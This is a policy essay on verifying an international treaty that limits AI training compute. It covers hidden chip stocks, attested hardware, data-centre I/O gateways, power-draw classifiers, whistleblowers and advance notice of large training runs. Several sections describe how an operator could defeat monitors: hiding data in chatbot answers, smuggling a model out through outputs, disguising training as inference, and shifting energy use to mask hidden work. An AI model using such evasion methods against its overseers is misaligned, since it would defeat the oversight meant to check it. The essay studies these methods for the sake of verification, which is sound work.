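Koopmanschap and Barten think that closer investigation would trace many of the chips with no known owner, leaving roughly a million untraced. They treat this as an upper bound on the largest hidden site, since it assumes that all the missing chips are in one place. They expect hiding 100,000 chips to be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a state makes a serious effort to conceal them. They do not estimate how likely such a site is to be found.

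A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a companion piece to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, cites a higher figure, a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. The two figures are hard to compare because *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, assumes that the world will have many more chips by then.

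How much a hidden site matters also depends on what the treaty allows everyone else to do. If declared data centres could keep training large models, 100,000 secret chips would add little to the power of a state that openly used millions. Under the MIRI draft, everyone else would stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, while the same hidden chips could do more than 1,000 times that in a year. Nitze's standard requires verification to catch militarily significant violations, and a stricter limit makes smaller violations significant.

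Inspectors need to find a violator's site before the training finishes. Seizing the chips afterwards would be of limited use, because it would not remove copies of the trained model.

### Chips already sold or smuggled

Sceptics can point out that the count would start late. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, and these chips may not appear in any record that an American inspector could trust.

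Some of these chips are probably in ordinary companies that would declare them if Beijing ordered it. Investigators could look for others through dealers and repair shops, and governments could pay owners to hand chips over. More importantly, the problem should shrink with time. AI chips are typically used for only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new production, a hidden stock would grow old and nobody could replace it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would then matter only when a state joined the agreement.

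This reply depends on good monitoring at the factories from the start. It also assumes that old chips become less useful as they age, which is true only if better algorithms do not offset the decline.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state could split a large training run between many sites, each too small to declare. The draft forbids this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the original definition made the rule hard to enforce. It proposes a second limit, on the total memory of the chips at a site. According to its simulations, this would nearly double the cost of cheating, and a cheater would need five times as many sites.

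MIRI expects that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would report it. If 1,000 people know about the network and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 0.7 percent.

But states can choose loyal people, watch them and tell most of them very little. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s. Western governments learned its true scale only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, more than fifteen years after it began. MIRI's argument is more convincing for a company, or for a state that can't control its people so tightly.

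### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips five years to train today would take them 20 months with the methods available in one year, less than seven months with those available in two years, and about ten weeks with those available in three.

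Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

The threefold rate is an average of past years, and it could rise. *Pacing the Frontier* says there is a real risk that automated research will speed up progress sharply, but that the size of the increase is hard to predict. If the rate rose to tenfold a year, a model that now takes 16 chips five years to train would take the same chips six months after one year, and less than three weeks after two.

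The Director-General could lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They therefore want to ban research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff.

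A limit on algorithm research is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. A new algorithm can fit on a few pages, and its inventor can test it on a few chips. If AI takes over much of the research, tracking human researchers will also reveal less of it. Inspectors would have to check whether declared chips were running AI researchers, which is harder than counting the chips.

### Military models and military sites

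Training many military models takes far too little compute to reach any of these limits. An image-recognition model that needs 8 billion operations to process a picture needs about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on a million pictures, 100 times each, takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than two hours on one H100 and about 400,000 times below the draft's ceiling. Drones can use models of this kind to recognise vehicles, so limiting compute would do almost nothing to limit autonomous weapons.

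Limiting training compute could restrict the large general-purpose models that armies have begun to use for intelligence and planning. But the draft by Scher and colleagues allows less physical access to sensitive sites, where inspection would matter most, and relies more on automatic monitoring there. They expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners in their data centres. A rival would therefore have to trust equipment inside a building that its own inspectors could seldom enter. Proving what any declared chip is doing raises the same difficulty, but it is worst at military sites.

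### Models that already exist

The draft cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this and limit further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP, to try to stop anyone from greatly improving them. Reaching that limit takes about 2,900 chip-days at 40 percent of peak speed, or six months on 16 chips, which is few enough that nobody has to declare them. The limit on the number of chips therefore does much less to enforce this rule than to enforce the ban on training new models, and inspectors would depend more on whistleblowers and intelligence.

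An army may not need that much training compute, since new instructions alone can change what a model does. Scher and colleagues compare their ceiling to the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty hindered the development of larger warheads, but both sides kept the warheads they had.

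## Checking what declared chips are used for

A count of a state's AI chips shows how much computing the state could do, but not what the chips are being used for. The same 10,000 chips in a declared data centre might be answering users' questions, which almost any treaty would allow, or training a model far above the limit.

Answering a question, which is called inference, only requires the chips to run the model, while training also requires them to update its weights. An inspector who could read the programs would see the difference at once, but the operator will not want a foreign government to see its programs, its weights or its users' conversations.

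In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four co-authors drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to work out how inspectors could manage without seeing any of these. They divide the job into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- the operator really did the work it declared;
- this work complies with the rules;
- the declared chips did nothing else;
- the state has no hidden data centres.

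One proposal has six "layers" of verification. In principle, each layer could cover all four tasks by itself, so a cheater would have to get past every layer in use.

| Layer | What could reveal a violation | What inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The chips' designers and manufacturers |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | That no traffic bypasses the taps |
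| Physical sensors | Power use or timing that does not fit the declared work | That nobody has tampered with the sensors, and that the expected readings are right |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee's report | That someone outside the conspirators' circle knows, and dares to speak |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees | That the staff cannot all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacked files | For other countries, the government that collected them |

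### Security features in the chips

Some AI chips can already prove certain facts about themselves. The researcher Onni Aarne described two examples in a talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. With platform attestation, a chip can prove to an outsider that it is, say, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and lets outsiders verify which program is running there. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of this technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

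For a treaty, Baker and colleagues would also rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with system software that the parties have approved. The approved software would record each task and sign a certificate with a secret key stored in the chip. A certificate might confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that an answer came from a particular model. Inspectors would check the certificates without seeing the data.

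Chips could be designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, so a hidden data centre would soon be useless. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the inspectors only monitor the requests.

Built-in features would give the most precise evidence of any layer, because other methods rely on inferring a chip's activity from outside, but they are also the least secure at present. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. iPhones have become much harder to break into since the mid-2010s, but chip designers often put speed ahead of security and rarely invite leading outside experts to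 attack their products.

Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country's inspectors would also be relying on chips that the other country's companies had designed, a problem that better engineering cannot easily solve. Inspectors would have to compare the finished chips with their published designs, and nobody has a method for doing this at scale. This layer therefore looks better suited to a treaty's second decade than its first.

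### One check from start to finish

Inspectors could instead leave the chips alone and monitor what goes in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Combined with the secure facilities that Baker and colleagues propose, the gateway could work as follows for a data centre that declares a chatbot service.

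1. The operator gives the inspector a hash of the model and states which software and settings it uses.
2. The gateway copies all requests and answers, divides them into segments and computes a hash of each segment. Only the hashes go to the inspector. The operator stores the originals.
3. At the end of the month, the inspector picks 300 of the hashes at random.
4. The operator delivers the original segments and the model to a secure facility. The inspector's side supplies and guards the computers there, while the operator's side controls everything that leaves the building.
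5. A computer in the facility hashes the segments again. If the results match the inspector's hashes, nobody has altered the segments since the gateway copied them.
6. The computer runs the model on the same requests and compares its answers with the recorded ones.
7. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

The operator also needs to know that the gateway is not sending the inspector anything else, so a splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of whatever goes to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the gateway needs no processor that both sides trust, because each side can check the other's equipment in this way.

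If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the data centre produced a million segments that month or a billion.

Suppose the operator secretly moves a tenth of its chips to training and invents chatbot conversations to account for them. About 10 percent of the segments are then false, and a sample of 29 gives the inspector a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But the operator could instead report only its honest work and claim that the other chips were idle. Every segment would then pass the check, no matter how many the inspector sampled.

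The gateway offers some protection against this, because a secretly trained model is of limited use to the operator until it leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues concede that the gateway would not prevent the training, and that an operator could run a hidden model on site and send out only short conclusions. They also found that an operator could hide information in the chatbot's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a large data centre could smuggle out a whole model this way in under three days.

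Taps between the chips would detect training better, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange data about its weights. But the equipment that carries this traffic is proprietary and sometimes comes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. A simpler idea, which Scher and Thiergart explored in 2024, is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that the groups can serve users but cannot efficiently train one large model together.

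### Getting the same answer twice

Step 6 depends on the computer in the facility reproducing the recorded answer. As with retraining a model, rounding can make results differ slightly even when nobody has cheated, especially if the computer uses a different type of chip. Inspectors can either tolerate small differences or try to eliminate them.

*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, allows small numerical differences. It reliably detects a wrongly configured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the operator can keep its standard software. But it judges the batch as a whole and cannot identify which answer was wrong. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also allows a small numerical difference. Its method repeats recorded blocks of fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) as well as inference in a sealed part of a chip.

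Any tolerance leaves room for cheating, because the operator can hide information in differences that inspectors have agreed to ignore. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a tolerance is often unnecessary. Popular inference programs reproduce their output bit for bit if the person repeating the work knows enough about the original conditions, such as which requests the chips processed together. Cankaya's software also imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so inspectors would not need to own the same type. The rounding errors then help inspectors by revealing which hardware and software produced an answer.

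One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating a chip in software takes about 10,000 times as long as using the chip. If each of the 300 segments originally took one chip one second, repeating them all this way would take one machine 35 days, or 35 machines one day. That is practical for a sample of inference, but repeating segments of a large training run would take far more machine time, so inspectors would need the real chips or a close substitute.

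### Looking for work that nobody declared

An operator that leaves work out of its declaration still has to power the chips that do it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose installing sensors and comparing their readings with the declared work. Signs of hidden computing would be that the declared tasks take longer than they should, that the chips use more electricity than those tasks need, or that the pattern of the readings doesn't fit the declared work.

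Suppose the sensors show 10,000 H100s busy 95 percent of the time, but the declared answers account for only 80 percent of the time. The missing 15 percent is equivalent to 1,500 chips running full time. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about 19 days.

In practice inspectors could not calculate the missing share so exactly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden work a power meter would miss. An operation does not cost a fixed amount of energy. The cost depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying, the format in which it stores them and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, the hidden work that could escape notice, as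 a share of the site's capacity, is at most

β = h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r₃ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. If the declared work uses half the capacity, a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one uses at least 0.8, then β is 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.8, or 25 percent.

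Kimpson and colleagues measured β on Nvidia A100 chips. With only the power reading, β was 116 percent in the worst case. It can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They also showed that an operator who deliberately kept the total energy at the expected level could hide at least 41 percent. In the most favourable case, where inspectors could repeat the declared work and measure the energy it needed, β fell to 5.9 percent.

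If that last figure also applied to 10,000 H100s, the operator might be able to hide 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days, but would need more than 50 years to hide 10²⁷. Like the search for hidden data centres, power meters might be enough to verify a high limit on training but not a low one.

### Telling training from use

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the weights.

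Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise in turn, after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time, but the other only 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent. A state would probably accept a slowdown of this size if it could break the treaty unnoticed, so inspectors have to worry about disguises that nobody has tried yet.

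*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that records the power pattern of the declared work and then raises an alarm for anything that looks different, so it doesn't have to anticipate disguises. In a test on one H200 with a small language model, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

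An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The system reacted just as strongly to ordinary non-AI calculations as to training, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

The system's weak point is the original recording. If inspectors forget to record one of the declared tasks, the system raises constant alarms, which at least shows them that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and run some known training from time to time to check that the alarm still works. They would also need recordings from several days, because a system that used a recording from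 a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

Nobody has shown that this works for a whole data centre. At the rate in Kimpson's test, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run should produce. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from the power use of an entire site, but they used simulated data because they had no real readings.

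Even a perfect classifier would leave two problems. First, training and use are becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is ordinary inference, and updates its weights only between batches. Second, a treaty may allow some training, and a run that stops just below the limit has the same power pattern as one that will continue past it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Baker and colleagues therefore treat classification only as a supplement to repeating the work and accounting for each chip's time.

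### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People could reveal violations that the equipment misses. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot false statements. They also propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for the state to isolate potential informants. States could accept anonymous reports and offer rewards for information.

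Employees might unintentionally reveal something in interviews, for example if two engineers described the same training run differently. Inspectors would have to keep to an agreed list of subjects, because discussing how a company trains its models could easily expose trade secrets. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

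National intelligence agencies can work without the host country's cooperation. Smaller countries would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other, and might reasonably doubt an accusation if they could not see the evidence.

A fairly large number of people might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Secret tampering with chips or sensors would involve even more people, so this layer also helps protect the technical ones. But the Soviet Union employed many more people in its biological weapons programme and still hid the programme's scale for more than fifteen years.

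Automation could make violations harder to detect by reducing the number of engineers who have to know about them. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour from its models, but it would need people to do so, and they might reveal it.

### How ready the methods are

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US-Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (24 November 2026), divides verification into three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The six layers fit this division fairly well if oversight means audits and people, proof means evidence that anyone can recompute, and infrastructure means equipment in or around the chips.

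On that reading, states could begin oversight soonest, because it needs no new technology, but oversight depends on what the host lets inspectors see and what its employees are willing to say. Audits that rely on a company's own reports add little on their own, and the UN's scientific advisers warn that such reports do not replace outside verification. Proof reveals the least information and gives the clearest answers, but mainly about work that the operator has declared. Infrastructure is the best way to detect undeclared work on declared chips, but it is also the slowest and most expensive, since someone has to install and guard equipment at every site. A treaty would probably need all three.

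Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity and governments and companies will have to help find practical arrangements. Cryptographic proofs that keep the underlying data secret have supporters in both China and the United States, perhaps because they require the least trust. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, and an American article in Lawfare both point to them.

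The most systematic assessment of readiness is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verifiability as "very limited" at the time and "limited" after the same effort. They reached their conclusion about data centres despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split training between many small sites and that treaties will have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

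Their plan requires special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where computers can run the tests. Seventeen months later, neither exists in a form that rival states could use. Engineers have made more progress on the parts:

- Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. It also hosted the chip that Kimpson and that Gargiulo and Kulp used.
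- Lucid Computing, a start-up, is installing monitoring equipment on H100 servers at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute's own specialists will try to defeat the equipment, and the company does not see their test plan in advance.
- MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a complete system and follows a check from the operator's servers to the auditor's result. A version for an online forum, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, invites readers to find faults in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

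Amodo's account of its own pilot and Lucid Computing's includes no results yet. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway exists only as a design and a slow software simulation, although they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The published tests of current probes used one chip at a time, but a treaty might need a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. No AI chip has security features that a rival state would have good reason to trust.

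Rival governments could do some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concluded that research on verification may be particularly suitable for such cooperation. Its precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar experiment for AI could begin with a single rack of old chips running a public model, so neither side would risk any secrets. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that one partner could plant a backdoor in jointly developed equipment.

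### Monitors that spy, and sites that stay closed

An operator has good reason to fear that monitoring equipment could expose confidential data. A network tap handles the operator's most valuable data, and even a simple current probe can pick up more than the probe's owner admits. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and other leaked signals to reconstruct users' text.

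Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties should use the same simple device, with a published design. The host would scan each one, take a random sample apart and strictly limit what the rest could transmit. Slower sensors might also help, since a sensor that records less should usually leak less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier remained almost as accurate when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. These precautions would probably satisfy a company that runs a chatbot, as long as its government insisted on the treaty.

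These safeguards are less likely to satisfy an army. Hashes reveal nothing about the content of the army's work, but their number and timing show when a command is unusually busy, perhaps because it is preparing an offensive. The 300 random segments might include intelligence reports or lists of targets. Only a verdict would leave the secure facility, but the army would have to bring this secret material into a building full of a rival's computers.

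Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state could do its large-scale training in data centres that inspectors can monitor, and keep a fixed number of unmonitored chips for secret work. How large this exemption could be depends on the treaty's compute limit. An exemption for 1,000 H100s would defeat the MIRI draft but barely weaken a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

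## Advance notice of large training runs and the secrets it exposes

States that can't agree on a ceiling for AI training might still agree to tell each other when a large training run is about to start. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses such an agreement between the United States and China as a test case. Each country would have to declare in advance any run above a set amount of training compute and let it be monitored. Failing to declare such a run would be a violation, but the agreement wouldn't limit the size of declared runs.

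Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects both governments to pass laws that make AI laboratories, cloud companies and other owners of large clusters keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would receive narrow reports on how the chips were used and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, it could ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on which breaches were serious and what their consequences would be.

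### Between a notification and a cap

Under Daley's agreement, a state would give up only the option of training a large model in secret. The agreement goes further than a confidence-building measure because the duty to declare is binding and the other side can check it, but it stops short of a cap because neither side has to train smaller models. It also does none of the things that Lamberth and Scharre use to distinguish arms control agreements, which are denying states a technology, banning a weapon, limiting how many they may own, and regulating its use in war.

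In return, each side would be surprised less often. Suppose an American company trains a model that can break into Chinese networks their engineers thought were safe. If Beijing first learns of the model when the break-ins start, it has to repair everything at once. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 9.5 months on 100,000 H100s, so notice sent a month before the start would give more than ten months' warning before training ends. On a million H100s, the run would take about a month, and the warning would shrink to about two months. The United States would get the same warning about Chinese runs, including military ones that nobody would otherwise announce.

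A notice could also make a race worse. A government that learns a rival is planning a training run ten times the size of its own may order a bigger one. But without notices, it has to guess what its rivals are doing, and it may order a bigger run in response to one that does not exist.

The size of a training run only roughly indicates what the model will be able to do. Better algorithms would weaken this threshold like any other, and Daley adds that models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without new training.

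### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rival states often fail to agree on limiting weapons, even though arming is expensive and both would be better off keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state can remove that fear by letting the other inspect it. In their model, if inspections did no other harm, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

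Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. They need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. Let τ_min be the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and τ_max the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. If a state's own intelligence gathering can't reach τ_min, a deal is possible only when τ_min ≤ τ_max.

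τ_min depends on how quickly a cheater could arm and how much it would gain. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most convincing case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Many of the disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the security office that guarded him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

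Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", its low stocks of war material.

The INF Treaty shows that the trade-off can ease. The United States dropped its demand for access at any time and place, and relied instead on measures such as the scanner at Votkinsk, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The trade-off eased partly because of such measures and partly because Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

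### When no level of access works

An example with invented numbers shows how a deal can fail. Suppose China wants to check that the United States declares all its large training runs. The United States would gain 30 points from a secret run if nobody noticed and lose 20 if China found out in time. If p is the chance of detection, the United States gains nothing on average by cheating when 20p ≥ 30(1 − p), so p must be at least 60 percent. The same reasoning applies if the United States is checking China.

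Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 15 points to China. If the secrets China learned under the agreement were worth more than 15 in a race or a war, it would gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting them. The United States would foresee this and refuse the access.

| Access | Chance of detection | Value of exposed secrets | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 | Detects too little |
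| Chip counts at declared sites | 50% | 10 | Detects too little |
| Chip counts plus power and network sensors | 70% | 30 | Exposes too much |
| Full access to programs and logs | 95% | 60 | Exposes too much |

None of the four deals is acceptable to both sides. But if engineers built sensors that reported only whether the readings fit the declaration, and this reduced the exposure in the third row from 30 to 10, both sides could accept that deal. Detection would stay at 70 percent.

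Requiring only advance notice of large training runs, rather than limiting them, would also make an agreement easier to verify. A state that may train whatever it likes gains only surprise by hiding a run. If hiding a run is worth 10 points instead of 30, a 33 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it, and counting chips can provide that. But an agreement that only gives warning is probably also worth less to China. If its value to China fell from 15 points to 8, even chip counts would expose too many secrets for the agreement to be worthwhile.

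### Dual use, in two parts

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They ask how easily an observer can tell a dual-use technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how much else they will see.

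They applied this to 24 weapon technologies. Nuclear plants score badly on the first question, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But these plants are isolated from most other military and civilian activity, so inspectors learn little else there, and states have let them in. Navies use warships for many purposes, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, so states could rely on their own intelligence.

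Technologies that score badly on both questions have almost no arms control. They include cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, spacecraft. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The Americans refused but struggled to propose a way to verify that the shuttle was harmless. The one treaty in this group, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspections.

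Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join this group, and suggest regulating how states use it instead of what they own. But the 24 technologies they studied exclude components such as microprocessors, so they did not test whether states could control AI chips. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to spot, but the same machines may serve a research laboratory, a business and an intelligence agency.

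Advance notice would apply to every run above the threshold, so inspectors would not have to decide which ones were military. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made tanks easy to police but also deprived everyone of lorries. A duty to give notice would disrupt the civilian economy far less, because owners could still carry out any run they declared. It would not solve the problem of exposing secrets, because an inspector at a cluster might still learn about everything else that runs there.

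### Daley's warnings

The first of Daley's three warnings is about the trade-off between verification and secrecy. To confirm the size of a run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work.

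His second warning is that better analysis helps spies as much as inspectors. A series of harmless-looking reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. Because the rival can also keep the data, a government has to consider what future AI systems might infer from the records it hands over. Soviet officials may have had a similar worry in 1990, when they objected to the Votkinsk scanner's data tapes.

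The third comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists can estimate how likely a violation is to escape detection, but politicians decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse, and the numbers above show how. With the improved sensors, the deal had a 70 percent chance of detection and an exposure of 10. Suppose better AI lets China infer more from the same readings, and the exposure rises to 18. That is above the 15 the United States will accept, so it removes some sensors, and detection falls to 55 percent. Critics in Beijing now call the agreement unverifiable and demand 80 percent. Only full access could provide that, and Washington will not grant it, so better analysis has ended a workable agreement.

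Daley argues that this loop exists but does not measure it, and the INF talks suggest that it can also work in reverse. In those talks, a narrower inspection reduced the fear of spying and helped make a treaty possible. But the length of a missile stage reveals much less about a country than years of records from its data centres, so the loop is a more serious risk for AI.

To slow it down, Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check what the equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and what they passed on. The gateway that gives a data centre's operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector allows part of this checking. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Even a perfect filter could not stop a rival from combining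 the permitted answers with intelligence it has gathered itself.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

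Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and 5 of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would have a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better than random. But no calculation could settle whether three or seven visits were enough, because that depended on how much a few hidden tests would matter and how much an inspector might see on the way.

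According to Daley, neither number, three or seven, came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the text of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests also pointed out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but a cheater would have needed suitable rock and a way to dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters assumed the opposite. A threshold for training runs invites the same argument, because a state could split a run between hundreds of small sites. Governments will have to decide whether that is likely enough to justify more intrusive inspections.

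Daley would have experts test such objections before negotiators rely on them. The experts would work from agreed assumptions about the cheater and disclose their funding, and others would independently replicate their results. A panel could handle the sensitive tests and publish only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty, but this would work only if both governments trusted the panel.

### Why a leader might refuse

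So far both governments have wanted advance warning, but Daley does not claim that verification can make them want it. If a large enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the country that expects to gain that lead first gives away part of its advantage whenever it announces a training run.

Suppose giving notice would lower the leader's payoff by 40 points if its lead would otherwise have been decisive, and raise it by 10 if the lead would have been temporary, because neither side would have to mobilise in an emergency. If q is the chance of a decisive lead, the leader should agree to give notice only if 40q is less than 10(1 − q), so q must be below 20 percent. Better sensors would reduce the harm from exposed secrets, but they would not change the leader's estimate of q.

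The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects to arms control for AI in general. It thinks methods for counting and capping weapons don't fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. It also thinks that China gains if it speeds up while everyone else slows down. This is a better argument against a cap than against advance notice, which doesn't directly slow anyone down.

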